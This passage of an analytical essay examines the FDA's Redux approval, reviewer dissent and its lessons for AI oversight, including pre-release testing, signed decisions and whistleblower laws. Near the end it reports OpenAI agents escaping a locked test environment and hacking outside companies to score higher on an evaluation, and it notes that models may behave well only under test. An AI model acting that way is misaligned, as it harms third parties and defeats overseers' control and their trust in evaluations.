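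Researchers did many such studies after the withdrawal. Bechtle reviewed 14 main studies and several others, which together covered more than 12,000 users. People who had taken the drugs for less than three months had no significant increase in leaks that met the FDA's definition. After three to six months of use, mild leaks of the aortic valve became more common, and the risk grew with longer use. The studies found no significant increase in moderate or severe leaks of the mitral valve. In one study, 2.5 percent of fen-phen users had such a leak, compared with 2 percent of people who had not taken the drugs.

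This is puzzling at first, because the mitral valve was damaged in 86 percent of a further 28 cases that the FDA published in 1997. Perhaps the clinics saw a severe form of the disease that was too rare to show up in screening studies. Hershel Jick, an epidemiologist whom Bechtle quotes, thought most of the abnormalities were benign but that a small proportion of patients faced a substantially higher risk of serious disease. Both sides wanted the settlement, so neither had much reason to attack this summary of the science, but their experts did agree on it.

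The drugs caused plaques to form on the surface of the heart valves, which then could not close properly. Doctors had seen the same changes in patients with tumours that release serotonin. Pharmacologists later traced the effect to 5-HT2B, a serotonin receptor on valve cells. The body turns both fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine into norfenfluramine, which activates this receptor and makes the cells multiply.

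In 2020 the FDA approved fenfluramine again, under the name Fintepla, for seizures in Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy that begins in infancy. The label has a boxed warning about valve disease and pulmonary hypertension, and patients must have regular heart scans. The approval is consistent with Lutwak's view that a drug of questionable safety needs a large benefit.

### What the company knew about valve disease

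In the week of the withdrawal, Marc Deitch, Wyeth-Ayerst's medical director, said that American Home Products had first heard of valve problems in March 1997, from a Mayo cardiologist (Freudenheim, 1997, *Maker Had Issued Warnings on Diet Drug*). He later testified that the company had found no signal of valve disease in its side-effect reports before 1997.

The plaintiffs said the company had known much more. According to Bechtle, they pointed to medical articles, animal studies, side-effect reports, evidence about drugs with similar effects on serotonin, and an analysis that a doctor had prepared for Interneuron. They accused the company of failing to investigate any of it. One of their experts, the heart surgeon James Oury, was ready to testify that reports of valve disease in Pondimin users reached the company in 1995, before the FDA approved Redux. Another, John Gueriguian, whom the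 FDA had removed from its review of Rezulin, was prepared to say that a medical officer such as Lutwak would have recognized certain reports as a sign of trouble.

The company replied that it had given much of this information to the FDA, that none of the doctors who sent reports had concluded that the drugs were to blame, and that valve disease was too common for scattered cases to prove anything. The company thus accepted that there were earlier reports, so the "first word" in March 1997 can only mean the first time doctors told it that they suspected its drugs. The point about scattered cases is fair, but a company can investigate a pattern before anyone has proved the cause.

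The plaintiffs' animal evidence was weaker. Colin Bloor, a pathologist, examined heart slides from rats that Servier had given dexfenfluramine between 1988 and 1990, and reported more scarring in the treated animals. *Memorandum and Pretrial Order No. 1685* (Bechtle, 2001) excluded his testimony. Bloor had known which rats received the drug, and he could not reproduce his own scores without knowing. The slides also showed heart muscle clearly but not valves. Judge Bechtle also excluded Oury's testimony, but this does not affect whether the 1995 reports existed.

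The plaintiffs made one charge that ties the company's conduct directly to the approval. They said Wyeth-Ayerst held back a change to Pondimin's label until the FDA finished reviewing Redux, according to Pink Sheet's *Wyeth Delayed Pondimin Label Revision Pending Redux Review, Plaintiffs Say*. Internal messages about the timing of the change could prove or disprove the charge. On the valves, the decisive evidence would be the dated reports in the company's and the FDA's files, which would show what each had by April 29, 1996. The company handed over more than six million documents in the lawsuits, so much of this evidence probably survives.

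### Deadlines and commercial pressure

In a 2008 New England Journal of Medicine article, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether review deadlines make drugs less safe. They compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times, and counted later withdrawals and boxed warnings. The FDA replied that their data contained errors. Carpenter admitted missing four or five boxed warnings, said the agency's records had gaps too, and published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* reports that, for approvals from 1993 to 2005, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others. The original figures were 14 and 3 percent.

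The link remained after the correction, but these percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Reviewers may also take until the deadline on drugs with difficult safety questions, in which case the deadline isn't what makes those drugs dangerous. Avorn was not a neutral observer of Redux either, since the company had challenged his expert testimony in the diet-drug lawsuits.

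The timing of the Redux decision only weakly supports the idea that it was rushed. In May 1995, Interneuron answered the FDA's refusal. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003), an audit by the FDA's parent department, lists a six-month target for resubmissions that need a committee meeting. If a similar target applied in 1995, the target date fell in November, the month of the second meeting. That could explain why Woodcock thought a postponement would take too long. But the FDA spent five more months on the drug after that meeting, so the target did not force an approval. The agency's file should contain the actual target date, and the data Carpenter posted online should show whether Redux counted as a deadline approval.

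In surveys, reviewers across the FDA have reported pressure. Lurie and Wolfe's *FDA Medical Officers Report Lower Standards Permit Dangerous Drug Approvals* covers a 1998 Public Citizen questionnaire sent to 172 medical officers, 53 of whom answered. Nineteen reported a total of 27 drugs that they thought the FDA had wrongly approved, and five reported a total of six that they thought it had wrongly refused. Of the 38 who compared the pressure for speed with that before 1995, 34 said it had grown. Eight said they had been told not to give an advisory committee opinions or data that might hurt a drug's chances.

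Officers with complaints were probably more likely to reply. But even if everyone who didn't reply was content, 19 of the 172 medical officers is still 11 percent. One anonymous officer called Redux an "obvious example" of weak standards, citing its small effect on weight and the risks to the lungs and brain. The officer did not mention heart valve damage, which had ended the drug's sales a year earlier. This suggests that Lutwak's objections had support inside the agency, unless the officer was Lutwak himself.

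The inspector general's survey had a better response, 401 of about 846 reviewers, and more mixed results. Of those who answered, 78 percent were confident in the FDA's decisions about whether drugs work. But 40 percent of those with at least five years' service thought the process had become worse at allowing thorough reviews, and 21 percent saw little or no room for differing scientific opinions. More troubling, 18 percent said they had felt pressure to approve a drug or recommend its approval despite their reservations. The published audit left out that answer, but PEER, a group that supports public employees, later drew attention to it. The survey took place at least five years after the Redux decision, and the auditors did not judge whether any particular approval was sound.

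In a 1999 JAMA article, Woodcock and other FDA officials argued that the recent withdrawals did not mean new drugs had become less safe. Lurie and Sasich replied for Public Citizen that user fees had turned the industry into the FDA's client. The agency's own figures, which the inspector general reprinted, support the officials' narrow claim about withdrawals. Between 1.7 and 3.7 percent of the new drugs approved in each five-year period from 1983 to 2002 were later withdrawn, with no clear rise after the fees began. But the FDA approved 53 new drugs in 1996, up from 28 the year before. At a steady withdrawal rate, nearly twice as many approvals would eventually mean nearly twice as many withdrawals. The rate also does not count dangerous drugs that stay on sale with a stronger warning.

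These figures make it more believable that officials could override a reviewer's doubts because they preferred to approve drugs and address the risks on the label, though the figures can't show why Bilstad approved Redux. Seventeen officers in the Public Citizen survey reported 28 drugs that they thought the FDA had approved only because it required further studies, and Redux fits that description fairly well. Public Citizen reports that the committee had unanimously asked for a study of the remaining safety questions, but the FDA approved the drug without an agreed plan for one.

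The best evidence on commercial pressure would be Bilstad's own memo explaining the approval, if he wrote one, and the minutes of the meetings about the boxed warning. The FDA did not usually publish such reasoning. When the inspector general checked the agency's website for 15 new drugs approved in 2001, none had a summary explaining the overall basis for the decision.

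## What the case can and cannot teach AI oversight

Nobody appears to have applied Redux or Lutwak to AI by name, but comparisons between AI and drug approval in general are common. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) grew out of calls in 2023 for regulators to examine AI systems before release, and *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for an approval regime for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Carpenter (who also led the study of FDA review deadlines) and Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to block the product, and they think the conditions for it may not yet exist in AI.

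Writing on AI oversight is mainly about institutions and contains little about the people who disagree inside them. The Redux case is more useful on that subject. It suggests that a reviewer depends on evidence the developer holds, that whoever overrules an objection should sign the decision and give reasons, and that the objector needs protection afterwards.

### Evidence the developer holds

Lutwak could judge Redux only from what the company sent him and what doctors reported. If Wyeth held back reports of valve disease in 1995, as the plaintiffs' expert was ready to testify, Lutwak would not have seen them even if the FDA had been better managed.

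A company must register a drug with the FDA before testing it on people, and the agency follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company. The agency has less control after approval. Companies owed 85 follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26, according to a count cited by Carpenter and Ezell.

The *Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007* requires the FDA to screen its database of side-effect reports every two weeks and publish new signals of serious risk each quarter. The agency must also summarize the reports on each drug by 18 months after approval or after 10,000 people have used it, whichever comes later. Had the law applied to Redux, that summary would have been due at the end of October 1997, six weeks after the drug was withdrawn. The regular screening might have helped sooner, though probably not with the older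 reports that Lutwak found filed under other diagnoses.

AI developers share less information than drug companies do. Many are reluctant to describe their models and may not record their internal tests in detail. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with banking, where US government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something closer to bank examination in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside the labs. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*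 (December 2026). Sacks has a point, because large labs can afford to follow rules that would put a small competitor out of business. That is a reason to limit the rules to the largest developers, where evaluators could still see tests that outsiders never hear about.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three of the proposals in Congress, called SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would go furthest, by requiring developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. None of the three bills had become law by December 4, 2026. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

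An auditor whom the AI developer chooses and pays is in a weaker position than Lutwak was. Drug companies' fees help fund the FDA, but Wyeth could not pick its reviewer or end his contract.

### Signing and giving reasons

Sobel thought that if Bilstad wanted Redux approved, Bilstad should sign for it. Bilstad did, but the FDA did not usually publish its reasons at the time. Under the 2007 law, the agency must publish a summary review within 48 hours of an approval. The summary must cover disagreements within the review team, how they were resolved, and, if anyone rejected the reviewers' conclusions, why. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the rest of the file must follow within 30 days. Directors who disagree with the summary must write their own review. Once a scientific review is final, neither managers nor the reviewer may alter it, a rule that would have protected Gueriguian's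 review of Rezulin.

The FDA's drug centre also has internal rules, last revised in August 2025. FDA's *Equal Voice* (2025) requires the person making a decision to write a memo explaining it and describing how they considered any differences of opinion. A dissenter can file a statement that nobody may change or remove, and can appeal level by level as far as the commissioner's office. The manager who decides the appeal should then sign the decision itself, much as Sobel insisted. One awkward condition is that an appeal cannot include new information. The FDA counts a new analysis of old data as new, so a reviewer who reanalyses a company's figures must take the result back to the person who made the original decision.

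The approval of Forzinity on September 19, 2025 tested the published record. The drug treats Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that weakens the heart and muscles and affects about 150 Americans. Eight FDA reviewers recommended against approval, according to Medical Brief's *FDA clears costly rare disease drug despite objections* and Cardiovascular Business' *Some reviewers opposed FDA's approval of new drug for life-threatening disease*. Both rely on reporting by Reuters, although one copy of the Reuters story gives the number of reviewers as "nearly a dozen".

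The reviewers thought Forzinity was safe but had not been shown to work. In a 28-week trial, patients on placebo improved almost as much on a walking test as those on the drug. Charu Gandotra, the clinical team leader, told the office director, Hylton Joffe, that the company lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness, but Joffe approved the drug. Wingrove reported for Reuters that Joffe cited a 192-week study of ten people, without a placebo group, in which knee strength rose by more than 45 percent. Joffe also cited the fact that the disease is rare and severe.

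Joffe had some support. An advisory committee had voted 10 to 6 for the drug in 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Overruled Reviewers in Approving Stealth's Barth Syndrome Treatment*, and more than 80 doctors had signed a letter urging approval. The doctor who led the company's trial said patients had made real gains that were unlikely without treatment. The FDA required a four-year follow-up study. Joffe may still have been wrong, since ten patients without a comparison group are weak evidence. But a reporter could read both his reasons and his staff's objections soon after the approval, which nobody could do for Redux.

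The FDA's written record of disagreements among reviewers may be getting worse. In 2019 the agency began to replace separate reviews from each discipline with one joint document. When Public Citizen asked for the individual reviews behind Balversa, a cancer drug, the FDA eventually answered that it had none. A rule against altering finished reviews doesn't help a dissenter who never wrote a separate one. Joint documents can still include disagreement, but they make it easier for a team to play it down.

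The US government's testing of AI models is much less publicly documented. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

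The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in July that no one knows what made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). People who favour pre-release vetting have as much reason to want an explanation as Cato, which dislikes such vetting in general. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether officials followed their own testers or overruled them, either to block a release or to allow one.

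AI companies could keep a file like the FDA's without waiting for a law. Before each major release, safety staff would record their recommendations, and the executive who approved the release would sign an answer to any objection. The published version could leave out trade secrets and details useful to attackers.

### Protecting the dissenter

Lutwak said the FDA moved him to dull work after the withdrawal. In its rules, the FDA now promises to protect staff from retaliation for differing opinions. But the appeals process covers regulatory and policy decisions, not personnel matters, so a reviewer could not use it to contest a reassignment like his.

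A recent dispute at OpenAI is just as hard to judge from outside. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the company fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing looks bad for the company but doesn't establish its motive. A signed and dated objection would at least have shown what she warned about and when.

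Some of the older barriers were contractual. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, which later backed down. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks they feared involved nothing illegal. Lutwak's complaint wasn't about lawbreaking either, since the FDA can legally approve a drug that its reviewer thinks is too dangerous.

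California's *SB 53*, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills the gap. It bars developers from using contracts or policies to stop staff from disclosing catastrophic risks or violations of the law, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. Staff can go to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers with authority over them. *SB 53* also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, to send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

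SB 53 gives whistleblowers narrow protection. All employees are protected when they report violations of the law, but only "covered employees", whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds that category ambiguous and notes that the law covers only people with California employment contracts. The law also defines "catastrophic" as mass casualties or damage on the scale of a billion dollars. An objection about children using a chatbot would probably not qualify, and a harm like Redux's, which built up slowly across many separate users, would also fit the definition poorly.

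The European Union's AI Act of 2024 extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. That protection, due to apply from August 2026, also depends on a breach of the law.

The United States has no federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on May 15, 2025, with support from both parties. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups have backed the bill, and Grassley argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from coming forward. Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows that the bill was still in committee in June 2026 and that only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored it. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand the proposals before it.

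Staff who speak as a group have been received better. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives were among them, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

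A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, and later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In its statement on the letter, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), OpenAI agreed that AI development may at some point speed up so much that the world will need to pace it. But the signers asked for the ability to slow down later and did not oppose a particular product. A company gives up fairly little by agreeing to that, so its treatment of one employee who wants to stop next week's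 launch is a harder test of how it handles dissent.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Lutwak worked for a public regulator, but most AI safety staff work for the developer. Their closest counterpart in the Redux case would be a scientist at Wyeth or Interneuron who doubted the drug. That scientist may see more of the evidence than any regulator, but answers to managers who profit from the launch and has no public committee to address. Government AI testers are closer to Lutwak's position, and the FDA's rules on signed reasons and unaltered reviews carry over to them almost directly, while the whistleblower laws matter more for company staff.

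Companies also cannot undo every AI release. Wyeth stopped selling Redux 15 months after launch, and the number of new users fell to almost nothing. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy. If customers can reach a model only through the developer's servers, the company can withdraw it quickly, much like a drug, as Anthropic did last June. Even then, somebody may already have stolen the weights. Carpenter and Ezell add that an unapproved drug sitting on a shelf poses little danger, whereas developing an AI model can itself be risky. OpenAI's escaped agents, for example, did their damage during a test. A check just before release would come too late to prevent such harm.

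Drug reviewers usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have statistical methods for estimating how often they occur. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign reliable probabilities to the worst outcomes, or even list them all. Developers and customers can also modify a model after testing, whereas a pill stays the same molecule. And training may teach a model to behave well in tests but differently in use.

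Redux makes drug regulation look less orderly than one might expect, since the committee debated harm to the lungs and brain and missed the harm to heart valves. Agreed measures helped later, once doctors suspected valve damage. They could then scan patients' hearts, compare users of the drug with non-users, and estimate the risk by length of use. AI researchers have no equally settled way to confirm or dismiss a suspicion about a model.

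### How often an overruled objection is right

Willman's seven withdrawn drugs can't show how often overruled reviewers are right. Suppose an agency approves 400 drugs and later withdraws 10, including 7 that its reviewers had opposed. Suppose also that each withdrawn drug kills 100 people before it is withdrawn, and that each sound drug saves 20. The agency's reviewers could have opposed only a few of the other 390 drugs, or many of them, and the record of withdrawals would be the same.

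| Illustrative figures | Few objections | Many objections |
|---|---|---|
| Approved drugs that reviewers had opposed | 14 | 70 |
| Of these, later withdrawn | 7 | 7 |
| Share of objections that were right | 50% | 10% |
| Deaths prevented if every objector had a veto | 700 | 700 |
| Lives lost because sound drugs were blocked | 140 | 1,260 |

Giving every objector a veto would be a good rule at the first agency and a bad one at the second, but a reporter who studied only the withdrawn drugs would find seven ignored warnings at each. With these numbers, a veto is worthwhile only if at least one objection in six is right.

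Yet even at the second agency, a reviewer's objection is worth taking seriously. The agency withdrew 10 percent of the drugs its reviewers had opposed and about 1 percent of the others. That difference would justify a stronger warning or a quick follow-up study for any drug a reviewer opposes, and either would be far less burdensome than a veto.

In *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (2020), MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues reviewed the FDA's published files on all 174 new drugs approved from 2011 to 2015. They found some disagreement in 42 cases, but only 12 involved a dispute over whether to approve the drug. The FDA attached a follow-up requirement or a risk-management plan to 11 of those 12.

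*US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions* (Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues, 2023) follows the same 174 drugs after approval. The FDA later issued a new warning or took another safety action on 38 percent of the drugs that reviewers had disagreed about, compared with 62 percent of the rest. The objectors may have worried too much, or the gap may exist because more of the disputed drugs had a boxed warning from the start (48 percent against 31), which left less to add later. The researchers suggest that disagreement may prompt precautions early enough to prevent harm. If so, a reviewer who is overruled can still do some good, and Lutwak's failure to get his boxed warning looks more serious. Neither study covers drugs that the FDA refused, so both leave out the objections that succeeded in blocking approval.

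A drug's withdrawal also doesn't prove that the objector had the right reason. Lutwak's objection to Redux would count as correct in the table, although he had mainly warned about harm to organs other than those whose damage led to the withdrawal.

For AI, the result depends heavily on how bad the worst release could be. If a bad release killed 10,000 people instead of 100, and everything else stayed the same, a veto would be worthwhile even if only about one objection in 500 were right. People who expect catastrophe from AI can therefore accept many false alarms. But someone can justify almost any veto by imagining a large enough disaster, and Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the strictest rule merely because an exercise produced a horrifying result. A veto would also give a company that wanted to ship quickly a strong reason not to hire people likely to object.

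AI companies don't publish how many safety objections they overrule, so outsiders can't tell how often overruling one was a mistake. A company could start to find out by logging every objection to a release, checking each one a year later, and keeping a record of those that proved wrong as well as those that proved right.
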